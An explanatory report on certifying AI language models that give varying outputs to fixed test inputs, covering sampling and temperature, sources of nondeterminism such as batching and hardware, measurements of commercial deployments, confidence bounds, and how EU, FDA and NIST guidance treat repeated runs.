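# Certifying AI models on a fixed set of test inputs when their outputs vary

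## Why the same test input gives different outputs

Auditors commonly test an AI model with a fixed test set, which is a list of inputs that they choose in advance and give unchanged to every model or version they audit. They mark each output against a written standard. One pass through the list would usually be enough for conventional software, because the same program gives the same result for the same input. But a large language model, the type of text-generating system behind chatbots and most current AI assistants, can give two different answers when sent the same question twice, and sometimes one is right and the other wrong.

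Suppose an auditor tests an assistant that advises the public on welfare benefits. The auditor has 200 questions about eligibility, deadlines and payments, and sends each one 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation. This gives 4,000 runs, and the auditor marks the output of each as pass or fail. If the assistant gives wrong advice on one of the questions in about one run in 20, a single run of that question would most likely record a pass, but roughly one in 20 claimants who ask it would get bad advice.

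The auditor therefore wants to know the model's output distribution, which is the probability of each possible output for one input in a given configuration. The configuration is everything that can change the output, except the input itself. It includes the model's weights (the numbers set in training), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the sampling settings, the serving software and the hardware.

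### From scores to a drawn token

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, it computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out that this scoring is deterministic as long as the weights, the input and the numerical conditions stay the same. The randomness comes afterwards, when a routine called the decoder converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token.

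The conversion uses the softmax function. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, a positive number that the operator can set on many systems. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so that the top token takes nearly all the probability. A high temperature narrows them.

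Suppose a claimant asks whether she may keep a benefit while working eight hours a week. The correct answer is yes, and only three tokens have any real chance of coming first: "Yes" with a score of 2, "Possibly" with 1 and "No" with 0. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | "Yes" | "Possibly" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
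| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The model and its scores are the same in every row, but an answer that opens with "No" is almost twelve times as likely at temperature 2 as at temperature 0.5. A failure rate measured at one temperature is weak evidence of the rate at another, so temperature belongs in the configuration that an auditor records.

The decoder makes the draw using a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from its starting value, the seed. At temperature 1 in the example, a number below 0.665 gives "Yes", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "Possibly", and anything higher gives "No". The same seed with the same probabilities reproduces the same draws. Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group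 of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the model scores the vocabulary again, and the cycle repeats. A different token early on changes the context for every later score, so two runs that differ at the first word may end in opposite advice. The probability of a complete output is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens, so no one can write down the whole distribution.

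A pass-or-fail audit needs only one number for each question, the combined probability of all the outputs that would fail. The auditor can estimate it by sampling outputs and counting the failures.

In theory, setting the temperature to 0 should make every run of a question give the same output. The formula divides by the temperature, so it cannot use 0. Software treats 0 as a special case and picks the highest-scoring token at every step.

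### Variation that no one intended

In practice, the same input often gives different outputs even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test of Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company's researchers gave it the same request, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

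The root cause is rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and stores 1,230. Adding a second 4 gives 1,230 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, and stores 1,240. Thinking Machines summed one list of eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different results.

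The researchers reject a common explanation for why the order changes between two identical requests, which is that the many cores of a GPU, the type of chip on which these models usually run, finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. The researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results down to the last bit. A language model generating text also typically uses no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

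The researchers attribute the variation to batching. A server processes requests from many customers together, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. That number depends on how busy the server is, which no single customer can see or control. An auditor's question can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic each time it is sent. When the researchers switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, known as batch-invariant serving, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

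Most rounding differences have no noticeable effect on the output. At temperature 0, they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied for the top score. With sampling, they change the probabilities used to pick each token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several GPUs, batch sizes and models, and found the effect negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. In a benefits audit, the questions most affected would be those where two continuations are about equally likely.

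Hardware can also change a model's output. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, ran one open-weight model on two types of GPU with the same software and settings, at temperature 0 and with batch-invariant serving. On 650 identical prompts, changing the GPU altered 30 of the model's final judgments. Customers of a commercial service cannot keep the hardware fixed, since successive requests may well go to different machines. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single-letter prompt "x" over two weeks and recorded the log probabilities it returned for the next token. The values kept fluctuating around their averages.

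An assistant built around a model can also vary because the text sent to the model changes. If the benefits assistant looks up current payment rates or inserts today's date, the model receives different text on different days even when the claimant's question is the same. Hydari and Iqbal note that the auditor has not repeated the model call in this case. They propose freezing or replaying the retrieved material, the memory and the list of tools along with the question.

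The grading can vary too, because many auditors now use a second language model to grade the outputs. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested such AI judges on two simulated human-resources applications. On repeated runs the judges gave the same yes-or-no verdict more than 99% of the time, but for instructions that required counting, such as a word limit, the stability of their stated reasons fell as low as about 19%. This suggests that pass-or-fail grades are repeatable, but not that they are correct. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code to check anything it can, such as a word count.

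Outputs can also change because the provider has changed the model, which is a separate problem from variation within one model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that a provider can put new weights behind an old name, and Chauvin and colleagues add that some might quietly serve compressed copies to save money or lighter models at busy hours. Detecting these silent updates requires separate methods, but the distinction also affects how an auditor should plan the runs. More runs average out the randomness of sampling, but they average out the effects of batching and hardware only if the auditor spreads them over the loads and machines that real users meet. Sending 4,000 requests on one quiet night would not average out those effects. If the provider replaces the model after the audit, the earlier runs do not describe the new one, however many there were.

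### What customers of commercial services get

Suzuki also measured how much of this variation an ordinary paying customer sees. The October 2026 experiment covered seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each was available through two routes, the maker's own interface and a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, making 14 combinations of model and route, or "deployments".

The 70 prompts came from public US Food and Drug Administration documents on blood glucose meters. Each prompt contained the documents and one requirement. The model had to label the requirement "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence. Every deployment received each byte-identical prompt five times on each of two consecutive days, with temperature 0 requested wherever the interface allowed it.

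In 12 of the 14 deployments, the label of at least one prompt changed. In 10 of them, labels changed within the first day, on as many as 18 of the 70 prompts. The table shows how many prompts had labels that varied within either day.

| Model | Request for temperature 0 | Maker's own route | Cloud platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | ignored | 0, plus 1 between days | 0, plus 2 between days |
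| Gemini 3.6 Flash | ignored | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | accepted | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | rejected | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | rejected | 16 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | rejected | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | rejected | 22 | 27 |

The second column matters for anyone who plans to control the variation by lowering the temperature. Eight deployments rejected the setting. The four Google deployments accepted it without an error but ignored it. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation page confirms that custom temperature values have no effect on that model, and in *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google asks developers to delete the setting from their requests. An auditor who sends temperature 0 to these models and sees no error message could easily write "temperature 0" in the audit report, which would be false.

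Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which adds more tokens that can differ by chance. But when Suzuki reduced the reasoning on the eight deployments that allow this, the number of prompts with a changed label rose on seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own route, it rose from 14 to 42 on the first day. Labels were more stable with shorter prompts. On 49 prompts of under 9,000 characters, no deployment changed more than 7 labels on the first day, though nine of the 14 deployments still varied their full text on 48 or 49 of the prompts.

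Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that actually ran at temperature 0, behaved differently depending on the route used to reach it. On the first day, its label changed on 4 prompts through Anthropic's own interface and on none through Amazon Bedrock. Those counts alone are weak evidence of a difference. If the routes were equally stable, each change would be equally likely on either, and all 4 would fall on the same route with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. The full text of the answers gives much stronger evidence. It varied on 31 prompts through one route and on 2 through the other, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a million times. An audit report that names the model but not the route therefore does not identify what the auditor tested.

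Suzuki found that Gemini 3.8 Flash changed labels only between days. Within each day, its five answers to a prompt always had the same label, whether they came through Google's own interface or the cloud platform. From the first day to the second, the label changed on one prompt through Google's interface and on two through the cloud platform, although the model's identifier stayed the same. Random sampling is a poor explanation, because even if two labels were equally likely for each answer, they would split this cleanly by day only about once in 500 tries. Suzuki tested the model from the outside and does not attribute the change to a cause. It could have been different hardware, different serving settings or an unannounced update.

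It is less certain how well the numbers apply to other uses. The prompts used long regulatory documents rather than benefits questions and covered only 49 distinct device-requirement pairs, and Suzuki did not measure whether any label was correct. Suzuki also works for a company that sells a document-assessment system designed to give identical outputs every time, and so has an interest in finding that ordinary services give varying ones. Still, Suzuki simply counted whether answers matched, and any customer of the same services can repeat the measurement.

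How stable a model looks also depends on which parts of its output are compared. On the first day, Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's route, changed its label on 11 prompts and the passage it cited as evidence on 23. The assistant will look steadier if the benefits auditor passes any output that reaches the right conclusion than if the output must also cite the right rule.

### What a confidence bound promises

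Two deployments, Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's own interface and Claude Haiku 4.5 through Bedrock, never changed a label in the main experiment. They could still do so in later runs. Suzuki cautions that five runs with the same result rule out only a change probability above 45%.

To derive that figure, suppose that on some prompt each run independently has a probability *q* of giving a label other than the usual one. All five runs then give the usual label with probability (1 − *q*)⁵, which is about 5% for *q* = 0.45. If *q* were any larger, five matching labels would occur less than one time in 20, so the auditor rules out larger values. Smaller values remain possible, so the label could still change in four runs out of ten.

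This 45% is a 95% upper confidence bound. The same calculation with 20 runs, as in the benefits audit, gives about 14%. So if the assistant passes a question in all 20 runs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that it fails that question at most about 14% of the time.

The auditor can draw a much stronger conclusion about the list as a whole than about any single question. Suppose 120 of the 4,000 outputs, or 3%, fail. Another 20 runs of each of the 200 questions would probably give a different number of failures, so the true failure rate, meaning the rate over an unlimited number of runs on these same questions, may be somewhat higher or lower than 3%. A standard calculation puts its upper bound at about 3.5%.

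The 95% describes the method that produced the bound. If a hundred auditors independently repeated the whole exercise on the same assistant with fresh runs, their failure counts would vary slightly, and so would their bounds. On average, at least 95 of those bounds would be at or above the true failure rate. No auditor could tell from the results alone whether their own bound was too low. An auditor who needs more assurance can ask for 99% confidence, but will get a higher bound from the same data or need more runs to keep the bound the same.

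The 3.5% bound applies to the average failure rate across these 200 questions, not to other questions the public may ask. The 95% is the level of confidence in that bound, not the share of answers that are correct. Individual questions can fail more than 3.5% of the time. A question that failed on all 20 runs would account for only 20 of the 120 failures, so a good average could hide it.

An upper limit on the chance of a different output, calculated from repeated runs, is valid only if the runs are independent draws from one unchanging configuration. The Gemini 3.8 Flash result suggests that the configuration may not stay the same from one day to the next. On one prompt, all five runs on the first day gave the same label, and an auditor would have correctly put the chance of any other label at no more than 45%. On the second day, all five runs gave another label.

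## What regulators require when outputs vary

Whether a regulator will accept a model that answers differently from run to run, and perhaps from day to day, depends on the sector. European medicines inspectors have drafted a rule that would keep these models out of critical work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering whether manufacturers should measure the variation. The EU's AI Act requires consistent performance but does not specify how a provider should show it. Several of these texts are drafts or discussion papers, so an auditor needs to check their status as well as their wording.

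### Identical outputs in medicines factories

The strictest text is Annex 22, a draft addition to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines. Inspectors working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The annex covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

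Under PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a model qualifies for this work only if it is static, meaning it does not keep learning in use, and deterministic, meaning it gives identical outputs for identical inputs. Manufacturers should not use models with probabilistic outputs in critical applications. *Annex 22* concludes that this rules out generative AI and large language models. Manufacturers may still use a language model for less critical tasks if a qualified person is responsible for ensuring that its outputs suit the purpose.

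A language model can meet the draft's condition about identical outputs. Thinking Machines used batch-invariant serving to make one repeat its outputs exactly, yet the draft excludes language models by name. An image classifier that accepts or rejects tablets, meanwhile, might not meet the condition. It also runs on rounded arithmetic, so its confidence scores could differ in the last digits from one machine to another. The draft's glossary doesn't define "deterministic", and the draft doesn't specify whether the scores have to match or only the decision to accept or reject.

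Manufacturers also need statistics when a model is deterministic. The test data should represent the whole range of intended use, including rare variations, and there should be enough of it for "adequate statistical confidence". Suppose the benefits assistant were deterministic and failed 6 of its 200 questions. Running each question once would establish a failure rate of exactly 3% on that list. But if the 200 questions were a random sample of what the public asks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for all the public's questions would be nearly 6%.

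Much of the rest of the draft would work equally well for auditing a model whose outputs vary. Under the draft, manufacturers should fix the acceptance criteria before testing starts, and set them at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. They should record which data they used for testing, and when and how many times they used it. After the test, they should put the model under configuration control and have an effective way to detect unauthorised changes.

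The exclusion of language models is now in doubt. EMA (2026) told AI industry representatives in February that the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments. In May, EMA's Brendan Cuddy told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafting group would have to decide whether to judge models by their impact on the product instead of by whether they are deterministic or probabilistic. EMA then put the question to outside experts at a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026. "Regulatory Pathways for Adaptive/probabilistic AI models" was the first topic in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026).

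EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development (Annex 22)* lists the questions for the experts. EMA asked how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, which are checks that block or flag a model's bad outputs. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight is enough, and how a manufacturer can track a supplier's changes when the model runs in the cloud. None of the published questions concerns how many times to repeat a test input, although any evidence about a probabilistic model's failure rate depends on that.

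EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026. On November 4, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described it as a consultation draft. Dropping the exclusion might not allow much more use of language models. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points to other requirements that are hard to meet with a language model. For example, a manufacturer must show that the test data was not used in training, but customers of a commercial model rarely know what its developer trained it on.

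### Measuring the variation in medical devices

FDA once used a definition close to that of the European inspectors. Its 2019 discussion paper on medical software that uses machine learning called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. A language model with frozen weights meets the second condition, but it would not count as locked because it can still give different results for the same input.

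By November 2024 FDA was asking an advisory committee how to evaluate devices built on generative AI. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) records a recommendation that manufacturers characterise repeatability and reproducibility before a device goes on sale, along with error rates, hallucination rates and estimates of uncertainty. In measurement science, repeatability is how closely results agree under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when the place, the equipment or the operator changes. Twenty runs of each benefits question through one route on one day measure repeatability. To measure reproducibility, the auditor would have to repeat the runs on other days and through other routes, where Suzuki found some of the clearest differences. The summary gives no number of runs for either.

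On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper shows the direction of FDA's thinking, but it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence FDA expects from manufacturers, so they cannot comply with it or breach it.

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA doubts that methods designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" suit generative devices. Those methods depend on testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, and the possible range for a generative device may be too large for that to be practical. FDA is considering an approach closer to how medical trainees are assessed. The device would first undergo a set of benchmark tests. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic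 settings, for instance by running the device in a live clinic without letting it affect care.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary from a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, lists the ten elements of benchmarking in FDA's discussion paper. One is robustness, reliability and reproducibility, which FDA would test with repeated runs, paraphrased inputs, reordered inputs and long conversations. Manufacturers would test the finished device as configured for use, and would choose their methods and acceptance criteria in advance. The grader should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, even if it is a language model.

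An auditor should report results from repeated runs and paraphrases separately because they measure different things. If the benefits assistant answers the same question correctly 19 times and incorrectly once, the difference is due to chance. If it always answers "May I keep my benefit if I work eight hours a week?" correctly but always fails "I do eight hours a week, do I lose my money?", the difference is due to the wording, and repeating the first question would never reveal it.

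The harder problem is deciding what result is good enough. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticizes FDA for acknowledging that outputs vary without discussing how a manufacturer should define the requirements from which acceptance criteria follow. That is a fair criticism, because a measured failure rate of 3% doesn't show whether a device is good enough until someone has decided what rate is acceptable. FDA does, however, propose comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician, in passages quoted in DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Clinicians also vary, so such a comparison would be between two error rates, and the device's rate would have to be estimated from repeated runs or a large number of cases.

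FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), takes this as a sign that some of the testing burden may move to after launch. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, welcomes the idea. Lenz reports that FDA has been reluctant to do this in the past.

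Later runs can tighten a loose early bound only if they come from the same configuration of the device. If the supplier has changed the underlying model, the manufacturer has to start counting again. FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and FDA has not committed to any of these ideas.

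### Consistent performance under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but it is much vaguer about repeated outputs. Article 15 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also state the accuracy level and the metrics used in the instructions for use.

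Under this wording, the level of performance has to stay consistent. An assistant that words every answer differently could comply if its failure rate held steady at an acceptable level. Repeating the same answers exactly might not be enough if an update doubled the number of questions the assistant got wrong. Article 9 supports this reading because it requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. The Act doesn't specify values for those thresholds, a confidence level or a number of runs.

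The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. The list would probably cover the benefits assistant if it helped officials decide claims, but might not if it only explained the rules to claimants.

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Summaries written before the amendments give the old date, so an auditor should cite the consolidated text.

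The postponement did not apply to the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the kind that AI assistants run on. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself and demand access to do so. The Act does not specify how many times the Commission must run each test.

US banks have even less guidance. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on managing model risk, but it reportedly excludes generative AI. If so, a bank with a customer chatbot would have to find a testing method elsewhere.

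### Voluntary guidance on repeated runs

The most direct official advice on repeated runs is voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released it in January 2026 in a draft on testing language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST described the practices as preliminary and invited comments until March 31. NIST covers statistical models for test results in a separate report, NIST AI 800-3.

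In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which still links to the initial public version of NIST AI 800-2. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a group of public bodies from nine countries and the EU. It advises evaluators to run several trials of each test item, both to reduce uncertainty and to measure how much the outputs vary. It also advises them to weigh the number of trials against their budget and record how many they run, but it recommends no particular number.

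The network also warns that outputs still vary at temperature 0, and asks evaluators to document the provider and whatever they know about how it serves the model. It asks them to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and grading, and to report results with standard errors or confidence intervals. If a language model does the grading, evaluators should check its grades against human judgments on a representative sample.

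Evaluators must also decide how to combine the runs of one item into a score. The network points out that this choice affects what the test measures, and the effect can be very large. Suppose the assistant answers a certain question correctly in 70% of runs, and the auditor runs it five times. The expected score depends on the rule:

| Rule for scoring the question | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average of the five runs | 70% |
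| Pass if at least three of the five are correct | 84% |
| Pass if at least one of the five is correct | 99.8% |
| Pass only if all five are correct | 17% |

A claimant usually asks once and acts on the answer, so the average is the right figure for the benefits audit. Counting a question as passed if any run succeeds suits other purposes, such as finding out whether a model can do a task at all. If an audit report gives a pass rate without the rule, readers can't tell which row of the table it describes.

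The document mainly covers testing capabilities. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as well as the interpretation of results. The benefits auditor can follow it to plan and record the 4,000 runs, but it gives no method for turning 120 failures into a certified bound.

The network also mentions the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. This requirement is most naturally read as applying to the evaluation as a whole. If two teams run the same test and get failure rates of 3.0% and 3.2%, with overlapping margins of error, they have reproduced the result even if few individual outputs match.

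### Whether to require identical outputs

The best argument for requiring determinism is that it makes mistakes traceable. If a claimant complains about wrong advice, the operator of a deterministic assistant can send the same question again, get the same wrong answer and look for the cause. If the assistant's outputs vary, the second answer may well be right. The operator could use a stored log to prove that the claimant got bad advice, but might have to run the question many times to reproduce the fault.

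Determinism also makes changes to a system easier to spot, which is a considerable advantage for a factory that must detect unauthorised ones. An auditor who keeps the original outputs can resend the 200 questions later, and a single different answer shows that something in the configuration has changed. When outputs vary, a single different answer may be due to chance, so the auditor needs enough runs to tell whether anything has changed.

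Determinism does not make an assistant's answers correct. For the question that the assistant gets wrong in 30% of runs, fixing the output makes the answer either always right or always wrong. If it is always wrong, every claimant who sends that question gets bad advice, rather than three in ten. The auditor can easily find the fault if the question is on the test list, but otherwise the requirement leaves those claimants worse off. Claimants gain little from a guarantee of identical outputs for identical inputs anyway, because people rarely phrase a question in exactly the words that the auditor tested.

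A strict rule would also exclude most of what is on the market. Most of the commercial deployments that Suzuki tested would not run at temperature 0. If a rule required only identical outputs, a manufacturer could still run a language model on its own hardware. The draft Annex 22 goes further and bars language models from critical work wherever they run, so a manufacturer bound by it would need another kind of model for that work. If that model were less accurate than a language model, its outputs would be repeatable but patients would be exposed to more errors.

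People who would allow models with varying outputs often rely on a person to check each output. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance adviser and columnist for Pharmaceutical Online, describes a case that shows why this may fail. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing incidents, and its quality team approved every rating. Each rating looked plausible on its own. Bhandari and the company saw that one site's incidents were always rated medium or low only when they compared several months of ratings. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. Random variation did not cause this problem, but individual checks have the same weakness when outputs vary, because a reviewer who sees one answer at a time cannot tell whether the model gets that question wrong once in a hundred runs or once in three.

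On balance, identical outputs are worth requiring where an operator controls the hardware and has to reconstruct individual decisions, as in a medicines factory. Even there, regulators also need to limit the failure rate. For a public service that runs on a commercial model, it is more useful to require a measured failure rate with a stated confidence level, and providers can meet that requirement.

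## Deciding what the certificate is about

The auditor of the benefits assistant has to decide which failure rate to certify before calculating anything. "The model fails 5% of the time" could describe the 200 questions on the list or every question the public might send. The same 4,000 runs can give a narrow margin of error for one of these rates and a wide margin for the other, and an auditor who sees the results before deciding can choose the more flattering one.

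### Four meanings of a failure rate

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a single run of question *i* fails, and let *N* be the number of questions on the list. The auditor could certify any of four quantities:

- The fixed-set failure rate is the average of $p_i$ over exactly the questions on the list, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i$.
- The generalized failure rate is the average of the same probability over a wider population, such as all the questions that claimants send in a year. The list then serves only as a sample.
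- The worst-input failure rate is the largest $p_i$ on the list.
- The all-pass rate is the chance that *k* runs of the same question all pass, averaged over the list, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-p_i)^k$.

Three imaginary assistants show how much these can differ. All have a fixed-set failure rate of 5% on the 200 questions. Assistant A always fails 10 questions and never fails the other 190. Assistant B fails each of 100 questions 10% of the time and never fails the other 100. Assistant C fails each question 5% of the time.

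| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-set failure rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst-input failure rate | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| All-pass rate, 5 runs | 95% | 80% | 77% |
| All-pass rate, 20 runs | 95% | 56% | 36% |

The generalized rate is missing from the table because the list alone does not determine it. It also depends on what the public asks.

Assistant A is the easiest to repair because its operator can find the 10 questions and send them to a human adviser, whereas assistant C has no bad questions to remove. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument and recommends that evaluators report whether a model fails the same tasks every time or different ones on each run.

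Reading the worst-input rate straight off the results overstates it. If the auditor runs each of the 200 questions 20 times on assistant C, the question with the most failures will probably fail four or five times, an apparent rate of 20% or 25%. Its true rate is 5%, and the estimate is too high because the auditor picked the unluckiest of 200 results. The auditor can correct the error with fresh runs of that question.

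### Splitting the variance

To see how much a measured failure rate could be off by chance, score a failed run as 1 and a passed run as 0, and call the score *Y*. Pick a question from the list at random and run it once. The law of total variance splits the variance of *Y* into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{question})\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid \text{question}]\big)$$

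The first term is the within-input variance, which comes from runs of the same question turning out differently. The second is the between-input variance, which comes from some questions being harder than others. For pass-or-fail results with an average failure rate $\bar p$, the formula becomes

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side depends only on the average, so it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for all three assistants, and one run of each question cannot distinguish them. However, the assistants differ in how this total splits into within-input variance *W* and between-input variance *B*, and in their standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a result. With *R* runs per question, the standard error of the fixed-set rate is $\sqrt{W/(NR)}$. The standard error of the generalized rate is $\sqrt{B/N + W/(NR)}$,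 provided the questions are a random sample of the population.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-input variance | 0 | 0.045 | 0.0475 |
| Between-input variance | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Standard error, fixed-set rate, 1 run each | 0 points | 1.50 points | 1.54 points |
| Standard error, fixed-set rate, 20 runs each | 0 points | 0.34 points | 0.34 points |
| Standard error, generalized rate, 20 runs each | 1.54 points | 0.49 points | 0.34 points |

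If the auditor reruns the whole list on assistant A, the same 10 questions fail and the result is 5% again. On assistant C, a rerun with one run per question would typically give a result about 1.5 percentage points from the true 5%. With twenty runs per question, the typical error falls to about a third of a point.

The order reverses for the generalized rate. Another random sample of 200 questions might contain 7 or 13 that assistant A always fails. Extra runs of the first 200 would not reduce that uncertainty, so the auditor would need more questions.

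A real auditor has to estimate the two parts from the results. The variance of the questions' observed failure rates overstates the between-input part, because it also includes chance differences between the questions. With 20 runs each, assistant C's questions would show a variance of about 0.0024 although all of them are equally hard. Assistant B's true between-input variance is 0.0025, so an auditor could easily mistake one kind of assistant for the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) corrects for this by estimating the within-input variance, dividing it by the number of runs per question and subtracting the result from the observed variance. Without this correction, estimates of the between-input part for the difference between two models were off by about 70% in a test on 500 mathematics questions with five runs each.

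Wang also warns against estimating the within-input part only from how much the overall score varies when the list is run several times. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times that of an estimate from the individual questions. This works out to a typical error of about 70% using the overall scores and 3% using the individual questions. An auditor should therefore keep each question's result from every run, because the overall scores contain far less information.

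### The two accuracies in NIST AI 800-3

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) makes the same distinction between a list and a population. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. Subtracting each from 100% gives the fixed-set and generalized failure rates. The report evaluates 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages).

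Evaluators usually calculate an error bar by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of AI 800-3, explains that this error bar is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The standard deviation includes differences in difficulty between questions, which cannot make the score vary when every run uses the same questions.

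An error bar that is too wide can produce a wrong verdict. Suppose the benefits agency accepts a fixed-set failure rate of up to 6%. Assistant A's rate is 5% and does not vary, so it meets the limit. The usual 95% interval would run from about 2% to 8%, so the auditor would report an inconclusive result. Comparisons between models can also depend on which of the two measures evaluators use. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

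For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a method common in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form it assumes that

$$\ln\frac{q_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}} = a_j + d_i$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the probability that model *j* passes question *i*, $a_j$ is the model's ability and $d_i$ describes how easy the question is. The method treats the values of $d_i$ as draws from a bell curve. Because it uses the results of all the models to learn about each question, it can give narrower intervals than averaging the scores, and NIST found that it did so while producing similar estimates of accuracy.

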